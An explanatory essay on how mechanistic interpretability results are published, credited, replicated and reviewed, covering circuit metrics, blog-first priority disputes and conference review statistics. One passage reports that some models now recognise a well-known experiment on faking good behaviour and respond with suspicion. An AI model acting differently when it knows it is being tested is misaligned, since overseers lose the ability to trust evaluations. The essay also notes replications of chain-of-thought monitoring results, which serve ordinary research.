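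In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders (2024) found that faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to apparently insignificant changes in how researchers ablate the parts of the model outside the circuit. They concluded that the scores partly reflect the researchers' choices, and that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation used. A statement such as "the circuit recovers 87% of performance" therefore means little without an exact description of the ablation.

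The choice of measure matters too. Lan and colleagues warn that switching between probabilities and logits can change which components look most important. Suppose a model chooses between two answers. On prompts where it is confident, removing head A lowers the probability of the right answer from 99% to 98%. On prompts where it is unsure, removing head B lowers the probability from 60% to 50%. Head B has ten times the effect on the probability, but head A has the larger effect on the logit difference (0.70 compared with 0.41).

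In the five-organization report, one measure of a transcoder improved while another got slightly worse. The researchers trained the transcoder further so that GPT-2's predictions would stay closer to normal when it replaced the model's MLP layers. The gap between these predictions and GPT-2's normal ones fell from 0.33 to 0.20. But the transcoder's "replacement score", the share of influence in a graph that comes from the input words rather than from error nodes, also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705, so the graphs explained slightly less. The researchers didn't pursue the idea further.

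The problem remains with automated methods. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) tested EAP-IG, a leading method for finding circuits, by drawing new samples of prompts, rewording prompts, changing the settings and adding noise. The circuits varied greatly in structure. Méloux and colleagues recommended that researchers routinely report how stable a circuit is, much as pollsters report a margin of error.

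A researcher who has automated the search for components can rerun it on ten samples of prompts and report which components appear every time. This would take little extra work and would improve both blog-first and peer-reviewed publishing.

### Two explanations of one network

The best-known dispute of this kind is about networks small enough for anyone to train. Each network learns to combine the members of a *group*, a set of actions that can follow one another and that each have an opposite. Turns of a clock hand form a group, and so do the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Given two actions, a and b, the network must output the single action c that has the same effect as doing a and then b. Nanda's grokking study used the clock version of this task.

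In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed that these networks represent each action as a matrix (a grid of numbers), so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one action after the other. Under this proposal, the network scores each possible answer by multiplying the result by the matrix that would undo that answer, then adding up the numbers on the diagonal. If the answer is right, the matrices cancel out and the sum is as large as it can be.

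This is easiest to follow on a clock. The matrix for a turn through an angle θ has a diagonal sum of 2 cos θ. Suppose the task is to combine 3 hours and 5 hours:

| Possible answer | Turn left over after undoing it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 0° | 2 cos 0° = 2 |
| 7 hours | 30° | 2 cos 30° ≈ 1.73 |
| 2 hours | 180° | 2 cos 180° = −2 |

The right answer, 8 hours, gets the highest score.

A year later, Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied networks trained to combine rearrangements and proposed a different algorithm. They argued that the networks sort rearrangements into *cosets*, equal-sized sets whose members have something in common. For example, 24 of the 120 rearrangements of five objects move the object in position 1 to position 4. A different set of 24 moves the object in position 4 to position 2. If a belongs to the first set and b to the second, then c must move the object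 in position 1 to position 2. That leaves 24 possible answers, and a few more facts of the same kind leave only one.

Both papers passed peer review at machine-learning conferences. Lan and colleagues use the conflict between them as their main example of why the field needs better auditing.

The mathematics helps explain how both teams could find support in similar networks. A rearrangement can be written as a five-by-five matrix of zeros and ones. The number in column 1, row 4 is 1 if the rearrangement moves position 1 to position 4, and 0 otherwise. That number is 1 for exactly the 24 rearrangements in the coset above. One team could see a neuron that tracks this number as part of a matrix, while the other could see it as a coset detector.

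Wilson Wu and colleagues (2025) reconciled the two accounts in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. They found structure in the networks that the earlier teams had not identified. They also tested their explanation unusually strictly, by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every possible input. A poor explanation gives a weak guarantee or none. Theirs guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for just under half of the networks they trained on rearrangements of five objects. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

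The reviewers of the 2023 paper had no rival explanation to compare it with. Those who reviewed the 2024 paper could see the conflict, because Stander and colleagues discussed the earlier work. To settle it, they would have had to run both teams' tests on the same networks and then devise a new test to tell the explanations apart. That took a separate research project by another team. Releasing more code would have made the project easier, but rerunning the original code would only have produced the same two answers.

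### Second Look Research

Few researchers want to spend months checking someone else's paper, and a small group called Second Look Research now does this for AI safety. Zephaniah Roe, who supervises some of its replications, had complained on LessWrong that he and his colleagues were struggling to replicate several well-received papers. In *zroe1's Shortform*, he wrote that one popular paper was "mostly false" and that its statistics looked good only under a very specific way of evaluating the results. He thought a junior researcher could check a typical paper in 10 to 25 hours, and a small team could check most of the important ones for about $200,000 a year.

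He declined to name the paper when a reader asked, so nobody can check that accusation either. Another commenter said that many papers "only sort of replicate", and that whether this is a problem depends on what the authors claimed. A third said they would probably give at least $100,000 to an organization that did this work well.

Second Look ran a fellowship in the summer of 2026, which Roe publicized in the post *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab*. The fellows have published their replications on LessWrong, along with their code.

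One group of fellows used small artificial networks to reproduce the three main claims of a preprint by Stevinson and colleagues. The preprint is about superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions and the features interfere with each other. It claims that attacks on a network exploit this interference, that networks without superposition are harder to fool, and that an attack on one network works on others with similarly arranged features. ICML seems to have since accepted the paper under the title *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*.

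Some of the numbers were quite different, however. These are the shares of answers that stayed correct under attack in two of the networks:

| Network | Preprint | Authors' released code | Second Look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 features in 2 dimensions | 31.0% | 34.3% | 50.4% |
| 10 features in 5 dimensions | 87.2% | 97.0% | 70.5% |

The fellows had trained the two-dimensional networks four times as long, which made them harder to fool. For the five-dimensional ones, they used a stronger attack with several random starting points. The preprint describes such an attack, but the released code did not include it. A researcher who reran the code would have noticed the mismatch only by reading the methods section closely.

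Another replication tested a claim from Jack Lindsey's 2025 essay on the Transformer Circuits Thread that Claude models can partly control their internal states. Lindsey told a model to write out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "mirrors". The activations associated with that word were stronger when the model was told to think about it.

*Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* reports the same effect in all 14 open models the fellows tried, which ranged from 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. They used a stricter baseline than Lindsey, comparing the activations with those for unrelated words. They also had to correct for a few enormous activation values in the Gemma models, which otherwise gave very noisy results.

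The replication supports Lindsey's measurement but makes the effect seem less remarkable. Lindsey had reported a larger effect in earlier and less capable Claude models, while the fellows saw no clear trend with model size. Because even tiny models show the effect, the fellows doubt that it involves anything like a model reflecting on its own thoughts. They think the instruction probably just marks the sentence for certain attention heads to attend to, a mechanism Lindsey had also suggested. *Intentional control of internal states in Gemma 3 27B*, by a separate researcher, also reports the effect, but weaker than in Claude.

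A different experiment in the same essay has been harder to repeat. Lindsey inserted the activations for a concept into a model and asked it whether it noticed an injected "thought" and, if so, what the thought was. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports trying many injection strengths and several layers without finding one case that met Lindsey's strict definition. It also mentions another team's finding that large open models can detect that something is wrong but cannot identify the concept. Llama may lack an ability that Claude has, or the experiment may need different settings, and outsiders cannot tell which without access to Claude.

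Second Look now wants to repeat safety experiments whenever a major new model comes out. The group estimates in *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release* that this would usually cost up to $5,000 per paper, and plans to start with one part-time undergraduate. It has already found that Google's results on monitoring a model's written reasoning still hold for models such as GPT-5.5. Such experiments can work on a closed model because they need only its text, but studying circuits requires access to the model's activations.

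The group ran into incomplete code, unreleased code, and settings that differed from the published ones. Writing up a replication could take longer than the programming. A commenter raised the concern that newer models may have been trained on the original paper, which better code would not fix. For example, when researchers repeat a well-known experiment on whether models fake good behavior, some models now respond with suspicion because they recognize the scenario.

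## Who gets credit for a result first posted on a blog?

A forum post carries a public date, so its author can show when she had the result. But the date only helps her if other researchers find and cite the post, and if the people who might hire or fund her care about those citations. A conference paper comes out months later, but universities already have ways of counting it when they evaluate researchers.

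arXiv is a compromise. In 2022, an Alignment Forum author urged colleagues to put their best posts there and listed the benefits. Papers on arXiv show up in Google Scholar, the search engine many academics use to find papers and count citations. Newsletters and recommendation sites bring in more readers. Search results display the citation count, which attracts more readers and then more citations. Authors of machine-learning papers also look more credible citing arXiv than citing a forum. Finally, arXiv establishes whose contribution it was. The author worried that someone could take a result that existed only as a forum post, add a little and claim all of it, since forum posts might not count. This was a guess, and the author gave no example of it happening.

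David Manheim replied that a paper on how measures go wrong, which he had helped to develop from a colleague's forum post, received 7 citations in its first year on arXiv and 50 more after that. He said Google had not yet recorded any citations for two other papers posted the year before. Nobody knows how many citations the original posts would have attracted. Another commenter, who had written evidence summaries for government and industry, said the summaries almost always left out work that Google Scholar and the publication repositories did not index.

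An arXiv paper is still not a peer-reviewed publication, though Distill's editors had decided that even a journal's name made little difference.

Papers also matter in arguments about funding within the alignment community. When critics asked whether Redwood Research had produced enough for its money, they chose the IOI paper as its best published work and judged it no more impressive than two papers from much smaller teams. Nanda replied that causal scrubbing, which Redwood had published on the forum, was probably just as good as the IOI paper and had influenced other interpretability groups. He thought the biggest drawback of aiming for a top conference was reshaping the results into a story reviewers would like. He was still sad that the phrase "progress measures" had ended up in the title of his own grokking paper.

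### What ACL authors have to cite

ACL requires authors to credit any work that influenced them and, in principle, to cite and compare their results with all relevant earlier work, however it was published. Under its author guidelines, the same applies to any research that "appears sound", even if nobody has peer-reviewed it.

ACL still gives priority to refereed work. It expects authors to know every relevant refereed publication, but may excuse them for missing a preprint, especially a recent or little-cited one. If a preprint has a refereed version, authors should cite that version alongside the preprint or instead of it. Work that appeared less than three months before the submission deadline counts as contemporaneous, whether or not it is refereed. Authors should still cite and discuss it as far as they can, but they don't have to run new experiments to compare it with their own work.

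A rival group might have found the same quotation-mark circuit that the student posted on July 6, 2026. If the group submits to ACL Rolling Review on August 3, her post will be four weeks old, and they will only have to cite and discuss it. If they submit on October 12, it will be just over three months old, and they should compare their results with hers in detail.

The rivals may never have seen her post, though. Under ACL's guidelines, reviewers should then point out the post but generally not penalize the omission, and the rivals can discuss it in their final version. Once their paper is in the proceedings, ACL expects later authors to know about it but may excuse them for missing her post. The rivals could end up with most of the citations even though she posted months earlier and nobody acted dishonestly.

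She can protect herself by publishing a reviewed paper too, which ACL Rolling Review now allows even though her post is public.

### The logit lens

In August 2020, a LessWrong user called nostalgebraist published *interpreting GPT*, a post describing a way to read a language model's intermediate states. Academics have cited it since.

The largest version of GPT-2 represents each position in a text as a list of 1,600 numbers, which its 48 layers modify one after another. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a matrix to get a score, or logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. Nostalgebraist applied the same final step to the lists from earlier layers, as if the model had to answer early:

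scores after layer *l* = W × normalize(h<sub>*l*</sub>)

Here h<sub>*l*</sub> is the list of numbers after layer *l*, and W is the model's own output matrix. Unlike a probe, the method needs no training.

The early layers sometimes produced nonsense and sometimes a word of roughly the right kind. By the middle layers the model often had a fairly good guess, which the later layers refined. After "model with 175", for example, the lens showed "million" before the model finally predicted a comma. The correct word was "billion". Nostalgebraist cautioned that the activations probably contain other information the lens can't show.

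At the start of the post, nostalgebraist said they had not seen the observation made elsewhere. A reader later found a paper on BERT that had used essentially the same technique a few months earlier, and asked people to consider citing both. Other readers suggested comparing the intermediate states with the model's input as well as its output, so nostalgebraist added a section and revised part of the interpretation.

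The academic NLP researchers Katz and Belinkov used the logit lens in *VISIT* (2023) to study what attention heads output, and built a tool that draws a model's computation as an interactive graph. *VISIT* appeared in the Findings of EMNLP, one of the two leading NLP conferences, and cites the blogger by pseudonym, as "nostalgebraist (2020)", for the observation behind the lens.

The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes how later researchers extended the method, for example by reading a model's weights as well as its activations. It credits nostalgebraist's blog post, rather than the BERT paper, with introducing the lens.

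Preprints from 2026 still cite the post. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) calls the lens "a standard readout" but notes that it often fails at middle layers. In one example with GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave nothing interpretable before layer 21. The tuned lens, a later method, learns a small correction for each layer to address this. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) notes that the lens, like a probe, can't show whether the model uses the information the lens finds.

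One reader guessed that this was the most cited LessWrong post in the academic literature and asked for statistics, but no commenter supplied any. More than 70 later posts and comments on the forums link to it, which is evidence of influence but doesn't add to anyone's citation count.

The logit lens post became a standard reference without peer review. It is probably not typical, because the method is unusually easy to try and the post came with code that readers could run in a browser. The credit is also less useful to its pseudonymous author, nostalgebraist, than it would be to most researchers. A teaching page by Bau Lab, an academic interpretability group, attributes the idea to "an anonymous blog post", and nostalgebraist could not use the citations in a job application without giving up the pseudonym.

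### Who was first with sparse autoencoders?

In December 2022, Lee Sharkey and colleagues posted an interim report on the Alignment Forum about using sparse autoencoders to separate features in superposition. In September 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, including Sharkey, posted a paper on arXiv that applied sparse autoencoders to language models. Anthropic published its own results that October in "Towards Monosemanticity", a web essay by Trenton Bricken and colleagues. ICLR published the Cunningham paper in 2024.

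Saphra and Wiegreffe cite "Bricken et al., 2023; Cunningham et al., 2024" for the method. Cunningham et al. came out about a month before Anthropic's Bricken et al., but the years in the citation make it look a year later. The citation is correct, because authors normally give the date of the reviewed version, and ACL's rules encourage them to cite that version.

They credit Anthropic alone for the burst of work that followed, writing that its promising results inspired a flurry of papers and posts, and they list 11 of them. They don't cite the forum report in either passage, although Sharkey gets some credit as an author of the 2023 paper. One history can't show how the whole field divides its citations, but this division is reasonable as credit for persuading other people to work on SAEs and less fair as credit for proposing them.

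The ACL's three-month rule would have treated the September paper and the October essay as contemporaneous. The forum report was about ten months older than the essay, so the rule would not have excused an author who knew about the report for leaving out a comparison.

Saphra and Wiegreffe also cite work going back to 2018 to show that NLP researchers were already interested in sparse encoding, so even the forum report was a new use of an older idea.

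### Counting citations

Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, measured how other NLP researchers use interpretability work. They built a network of 185,384 papers from those published at ACL and EMNLP from 2018 to 2023, the papers these cited, and the papers that cited them. The ACL and EMNLP papers included 477 on interpretability and analysis, a broad category that covers studies of a model's behavior as well as its internals.

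A few famous papers can distort average citation counts, so this comparison uses pairs of randomly chosen papers from the same year, one on interpretability and one on another topic. In 2023, the interpretability paper had more citations than the machine translation paper in 57.1% of pairs, where 50% would mean neither topic had an advantage. Only ethics and large language models did better than interpretability that year.

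Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the subfield. Among the ACL and EMNLP papers, whose topics were known from the conference programs, only 37.1% of the 2,283 such citations came from other interpretability papers. This figure is more reliable than those for the whole network, where the researchers used a classifier to guess each paper's topic. In one check against hand-labeled papers, the classifier missed more than half of those on interpretability, so it must have counted some citations from inside the subfield as coming from outside.

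A citation doesn't always mean much influence. Influential interpretability papers were cited most often as background, less often for their methods, and least often to compare results. Of the 50 most-cited papers on other topics, 28 were not strongly influenced by any interpretability paper, according to labels from Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine.

These figures can't show whether reviewed papers get more credit than blog posts. Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that their starting set left out LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and Anthropic's essays. It also left out BlackboxNLP and the machine-learning conferences, where most reviewed circuits papers appeared.

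Their survey of 138 people in NLP found some influence from web essays. They asked how often respondents used concepts from interpretability, and gave examples that included induction heads and the residual stream, both of which Anthropic's essays had made popular. The typical answer was "often" among respondents who worked on interpretability and "sometimes" among the rest. The question also mentioned older ideas such as probing, so the answers don't show how much of this use was due to the essays. The respondents were volunteers, and 41% were PhD students, who may follow online research more closely than their professors do.

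### Earlier work left out

NLP researchers complain that circuits researchers fail to cite earlier peer-reviewed work. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote several who said so on social media. One described a "contingent of people studying LLMs" who ignored the ACL literature, and others said particular results were "not new".

In a 2022 guide to the field, Nanda credited activation patching to that year's paper on ROME, the fact-editing method, although Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues had both used the technique in 2020. Errors like this can spread because newcomers learn from guides whom to cite. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that popular introductions often started their language model reading lists with work from 2021 or 2022, too late to include either 2020 paper.

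In this case, credit shifted from two academic groups to a third, so blog authors weren't claiming an academic result for themselves. A referee might have caught the mistake, but authors also make similar omissions in papers. The paper that Belinkov criticized in 2023 for ignoring NLP work was on arXiv. Nanda has suggested one likely cause in his own case, writing on a forum that he finds literature reviews "pretty tedious" and probably does too little of them.

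The complaint is well founded for the cases its authors name, but nobody has counted how often circuits papers leave out relevant work or checked whether they do so more often than other machine-learning papers.

### Posts that people don't cite

Forum authors have the opposite complaint, that outsiders treat their posts as uncitable. In *Sayhan Yalvacer's Shortform*, Yalvacer thinks policy reports on the field largely ignore research published on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum partly because the sites lack a good tool for generating citations. This explanation rests on a guess about how a typical analyst works, and Yalvacer concedes that most AI posts aren't fit to be cited in such reports.

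In NLP, the complaint is hard to reconcile with the ACL's rules or with the many citations of nostalgebraist and Anthropic. It is more convincing for evidence summaries, because the people who write them may search only indexed databases and never see a post. A citation button would not help them, but it might help if Google Scholar indexed the forums, an idea Yalvacer also found interesting.

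## How well do reviewers and forum readers catch errors?

Researchers often cite results they have not checked, and rely on reviewers or forum readers to have found any serious mistakes. Nobody seems to have directly counted how many errors either group catches in interpretability research. The best-known experiments on conference review, at NeurIPS in 2014 and 2021, measured how often two committees made the same decision about a paper, which is easier than counting the errors they caught.

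### Two committees, the same papers

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 program, picked about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two committees. They divided the reviewers at random but assigned the area chairs by hand so that both committees had enough expertise. The committees worked separately, and authors had to write a rebuttal to each. A paper got into the conference if either committee accepted it.

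Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the results for the 166 papers that completed the process:

| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed about 43 papers, or 26%. The organizers had predicted similar rates, with Cortes expecting 25% and Lawrence 20%. Many researchers were more surprised that a different committee would have changed about half the program. Committee 2 rejected 21 of the 43 papers that Committee 1 accepted.

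In the experiment, the two committees agreed more often than they would have by chance, but not by a large margin. They made the same decision on about 74% of all papers, and each accepted about 50% of the other's choices. If both had accepted papers at random, at the conference's usual rate of 23.5%, those figures would have been about 64% and 23.5%.

NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when it had about five times as many submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the committees disagreed about 23% of 882 papers, and that 50.6% of the papers accepted by one committee would have been rejected by the other. The conference's growth had therefore not made decisions noticeably less consistent. The analysis also suggests that accepting fewer papers would make decisions more arbitrary, probably because a larger share of the accepted papers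 would be close to the cutoff.

Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the disagreement to differences of opinion. They modeled each reviewer's score as a sum of three parts:

score = quality of the paper + reviewer's general leniency + reviewer's own opinion of this paper

The variances were 1.28 for quality, 0.24 for leniency and 1.27 for individual opinion. After correction for leniency, quality accounted for about half of the remaining variation, 1.28 ÷ (1.28 + 1.27), and individual opinion for the other half. "Quality" here means only what reviewers agree on, so a prejudice they all shared would count as quality. Rogers, Boyd-Graber and Okazaki, in *ACL’23 Peer Review Process*, suggest that reviewers also disagree because some are experienced and others are novices with little training.

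### Why agreement is not the same as catching errors

Two committees can agree and both be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of committees that accept the papers with the most references. Their decisions would match perfectly, but they would choose bad papers. Two committees can also both accept a paper whose results depend on a bug in the code, because reviewers who only read the paper can't see the bug.

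Disagreement can be a sign that reviewers are looking for errors. Suppose four papers each contain a fatal error, and each committee has an even chance of noticing it. On average, both committees will notice the error in one paper, only one will notice it in two, and neither will notice it in the last, so they will disagree about half the papers. Two committees that never looked for errors might agree on every paper by accepting all four. The organizers of the 2021 experiment found cases in which only one committee had noticed an error.

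Counting the errors each committee found would be more informative. If each found ten errors in the same papers, and five were on both lists, each committee would have found half of what the other found. That would suggest about 20 errors in total, including five that both missed. The true number would probably be higher, because committees are likely to miss the same difficult errors.

Cortes and Lawrence instead followed the papers over the next seven years. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores did not correlate significantly with later citations. They traced 680 of the rejected papers to other outlets, and those with lower scores tended to attract fewer citations. They concluded that the 2014 reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

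Citations don't measure correctness. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the paper that introduced Doc2Vec, a method for turning documents into lists of numbers. It has nearly 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible. Readers have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet.

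Even prizewinning papers can contain serious errors. In 2022, ICML gave an Outstanding Paper award to work claiming that a way of compressing training data also protected people's privacy. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues replied that the method was no more private than a naive baseline, and that one of the proofs assumed something stronger than it proved.

### How much checking reviewers do

Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues (2023) report in *Program Chairs’ Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* that authors complained about 12.9% of all reviews. In 4.3% of reviews, authors thought the reviewer lacked expertise, and in 3.6% they thought the scores did not match the text.

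These complaints tell us little about how often reviewers miss errors. An author will report a reviewer who objects unfairly, but has no reason to report one who overlooked a mistake. Comments from the area chairs also suggested that many complaints were not fully justified.

Reviewers are supposed to resolve their disagreements through discussion. Area chairs started discussions for 2,901 papers, and in 27% of them no reviewer replied. When the program chairs looked into why one strong paper was rejected, they found that an expert who supported it had not joined the discussion, thinking a positive review was enough. A reviewer who has found an error may also need the discussion to convince colleagues who missed it.

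Many reviewers are also inexperienced or busy. Students made up at least 26% of ACL's reviewers in 2023, and the default limit was six papers per reviewer. ICLR acknowledges in its 2027 policies that checking whether a paper's main claims are correct can take a huge amount of work. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that even a motivated reviewer has only a few weeks, but finding a deep flaw and proving it matters usually takes much longer.

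### What forum readers check

Forum readers have no deadline, but their votes are a weak check because readers may upvote a post that is interesting or well written without examining the evidence. LessWrong lets readers vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, which helps a little. Moderators decide what belongs on the site but do not rerun experiments.

The most useful checks are in the comments. Lan and colleagues describe one under a 2022 post by the IOI researchers, where a reader retested the circuit with causal scrubbing and recovered only fractions of the original logit differences. The reader was unsure how to interpret the numbers. Lan and colleagues suspect someone may have answered the question since, but a newcomer would have trouble finding it.

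That comment raised a doubt but did not settle it. The logit lens post is a clearer example of correction, because nostalgebraist revised part of the interpretation in response to readers' comments. Both posts were about well-known models that readers could run themselves, and attracted people with the skill to do so.

A forum author can correct a post immediately, but correcting a conference paper is much harder. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the largest machine-learning conferences have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper after acceptance, and no way to attach a correction to it. Authors can withdraw their own papers but rarely do, even when they admit a mistake.

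Each December, LessWrong also holds an annual review, in which users nominate posts from the previous calendar year, write assessments of them and vote on the most valuable. By then, other researchers have had time to try the ideas, whereas conference reviewers can't wait that long. But people nominate posts they remember and like, so an error in a forgotten post will probably remain uncorrected.

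### Who is missing from the comments

Forum commenters tend to follow alignment research already, and they may know the tools for studying circuits better than a typical conference reviewer. But many NLP researchers never see the posts, so they can't point out a missing baseline or an earlier result. Sometimes a reader does point out earlier work, as when one found the BERT paper that had anticipated the logit lens.

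Schaeffer and colleagues have similar concerns about blogs and social media, where debates may depend on how many followers someone has and leave out researchers who don't use the site. Some criticism also never reaches the people who need it. One researcher found that a paper on a new training method had compared the method with a badly tuned baseline. He described the problem only on Twitter because he thought the field would not value a publication about it.

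Criticism can also go unnoticed after formal publication. Nakkiran's comment on adversarial examples, which Distill published in 2019, has 2% as many citations as the paper it discusses. Readers who find the original paper may not know the comment exists.

ICLR allows public comments on submissions, but they don't always have much influence on decisions. In 2024, Rylan Schaeffer commented that one submission had intentionally suppressed evidence against its claims. He says the area chair rejected the paper, but the conference overruled the decision and made the paper a spotlight. This is only his side of the dispute, and he and his colleagues warn that such anecdotes usually have two sides.

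### The flood of submissions

Reviewers now have far more papers to check. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop received 143 submissions for ICML 2024, 320 for NeurIPS 2025, and 801 for ICML 2026. The share of submissions with a single author rose from 9% in 2024 to 24% in 2026. One person was first author of six submissions in 2026.

The workshop's program chairs published an analysis of these papers in August 2026. Although they are specialists in the field, they had often read an abstract three times without understanding what it claimed. Before review began, they used software to flag abstracts that read as heavily AI-written and references to papers that do not exist. One chair then read every flagged paper. They rejected 59 of the 801 submissions at this stage for incomprehensible abstracts or egregiously fabricated references.

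They also ran every paper and review through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a passage is AI-written. Pangram classified almost every review from 2024 as human-written. By 2026, it flagged at least one passage in half the reviews and the entire text of 17%.

AI-written reviews gave AI-written papers higher scores than human-written reviews did. Papers that Pangram classified as heavily AI-written got an average recommendation of 3.82 from AI-written reviews and 3.08 from human-written ones. Better papers might happen to get more AI-written reviews, so the chairs also compared reviews of the same paper. On the 24 heavily AI-written papers with at least one review of each kind, the AI-written reviews gave scores 1.38 points higher on average.

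Language models may prefer prose like their own, or miss flaws that people notice. Reviewers who have a model write their reviews may also be less expert or less careful. People may mark a paper down because it reads like chatbot output, even when the research is good. The comparison covers only 24 papers and does not show which reviews were right.

Pangram measures writing style, so it also can't distinguish a careful researcher who had a chatbot polish her English from someone who had one invent the whole paper. Someone who rewrites a model's work in her own words may escape detection. Reviews are short, so a "wholly AI-written" label may depend on a few passages. Pangram's chief executive provided the software for free. That doesn't make the results wrong, but a test with another detector would be useful.

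Large conferences have the same problem on a larger scale. In its retrospective on 2026, ICLR reports 19,525 submissions and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers, or about four reviews per reviewer. It accepted 5,355 papers, or 27% of all submissions. Authors withdrew thousands of papers before a decision, so the acceptance rate among the rest was 39%.

ICLR ran two detectors on each review and alerted the area chair only if both classified the whole review as AI-written. The organizers did not punish reviewers for using AI if their judgments were reasonable. They were stricter about invented references in papers, which are easier to prove. Software compared each paper's references with databases and the web, and at least three people checked every paper it flagged. The software made many mistakes, for example when authors had translated a title into English. The organizers rejected every paper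 with confirmed invented references, though authors could appeal.

An invented reference shows that the author did not check the bibliography. It is weak evidence about whether the experiments are sound, and a paper with perfect references can still contain a serious bug.

ICLR also lost part of its usual discussion that year. A malicious user copied the names of authors and reviewers from the review system and released them, and the organizers then received reports of threats and attempted collusion. They froze the discussions, reset the scores to those from before the authors replied, and assigned new area chairs, who had to infer from the unfinished discussions what the reviewers would probably have concluded.

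### Attempts to combine review with openness

The workshop's chairs suggest publishing the names on every submission after double-blind review, including rejected ones. Authors might then hesitate to submit a paper they don't understand. ICLR has done this since it began open reviewing, and its organizers think the practice is especially valuable now, but it did not prevent the invented references of 2026. Publishing names probably deters people with a reputation to lose much more than newcomers, and an honest beginner whose first paper is rejected will find the publicity uncomfortable.

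ICLR has therefore also limited submissions for 2027. Nobody may be an author on more than 20 papers, and a new author may submit only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. About 20% of submissions in 2026 had no qualified reviewer among their authors. The organizers rejected a quarter of these before review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers by program committee members. But some were excellent, and a new author with two good papers of this kind will now have to hold one back or find a qualified coauthor. The organizers admit that the rule may tempt established researchers to put their names on work they did not do.

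*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal with no annual deadline, limits submissions more gradually. Its reviewers mainly judge whether the evidence supports the claims, so a modest but careful circuits paper should have a fair chance. After a surge in single-author submissions, the journal gave each author a yearly submission budget. A solo paper uses half of its author's budget, and a nine-author paper uses a ninth of each author's. Someone who submits one solo paper could therefore join at most four nine-author papers that year. Active reviewers and editors get twice the budget, which rewards them for checking others' work.

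ICLR's blog-post track comes closest to combining the two ways of publishing. Authors submit web posts that explain or re-examine published research, and reviewers assess them. A critic can therefore get a formal publication without claiming a new method. But reviewers check the post itself, and because authors choose which papers to examine, most papers will never receive one.

Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to go further and create a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Reviewers would judge whether a critique is correct and whether it concerns something important in an influential paper. The original authors could take part in the review. The conference would link each accepted critique to the paper it criticizes, so readers would not have to search for it.

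Some critiques already get into the main program, but Schaeffer and colleagues argue that reviewers are often indifferent to them or have ties to the work being criticized. A separate track could become a place for feuds, and critics make mistakes too. In one case, researchers claimed to have broken a defense against adversarial examples, then found errors in their experiments and revised the claim. Formal review of critiques could catch some of these mistakes, but it would add work for already overloaded reviewers. A track restricted to influential papers would not cover a little-known circuit that other researchers build on.

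### A proposal for continuous reviewing

Researchers could use Lan and colleagues' proposed platform to share code and follow-up experiments too small for a paper, as well as critiques and replications. Others could comment on a single graph or finish an abandoned experiment. The platform would record who contributed each result.

Users would also turn what they learn into guidelines. A researcher might propose that anyone claiming to have found a feature first run the same method on a model with random weights. Others would argue for or against the guideline with evidence from earlier experiments, and could revise it later, as people edit Wikipedia. Lan and colleagues want these guidelines to be minimal, because passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigor.

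The most original part of the proposal is a way to track what each claim depends on. For example, the graduate student's claim that three attention heads close quotation marks depends on an ablation experiment, which depends on her test prompts. If another researcher shows that all the prompts contained very short quotations, the platform would mark the claim as doubtful and alert anyone following it. With ordinary citations, a reader would have to find the flaw and work out which later claims it affected.

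Lan and colleagues also suggest using software to estimate how likely a claim is to be true from the strength of its supporting evidence. These estimates could look more precise than they are, because somebody has to decide how much weight each piece of evidence deserves. Lan and colleagues accept this, and describe the estimates as suggestions for people to judge.

They would use AI systems to trace long chains of claims, rerun code, and perhaps decide whether a user's vote is argued well enough to count. The workshop's results are a reason for caution about filtering votes this way. If AI reviewers favor AI-written papers, such a filter could give an advantage to people who argue in a chatbot's style.

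Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal has no users yet, and hope to test it through surveys and workshops. Because checking other people's work brings little prestige, they suggest that each user could build a public portfolio of reviews and replications, as programmers do with code. On a forum, one researcher similarly wanted reviewers to have a public rating for the quality of their reviews. Another replied that academics already have a reputation system based on citations and would have little reason to care about a second one.

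The amount of work is the bigger obstacle. At Zephaniah Roe's estimate of 10 to 25 hours per paper, checking all 801 submissions to the 2026 workshop would take 8,000 to 20,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work for four to ten people. Volunteers could check only a small fraction of the papers, and they would probably choose the famous ones.
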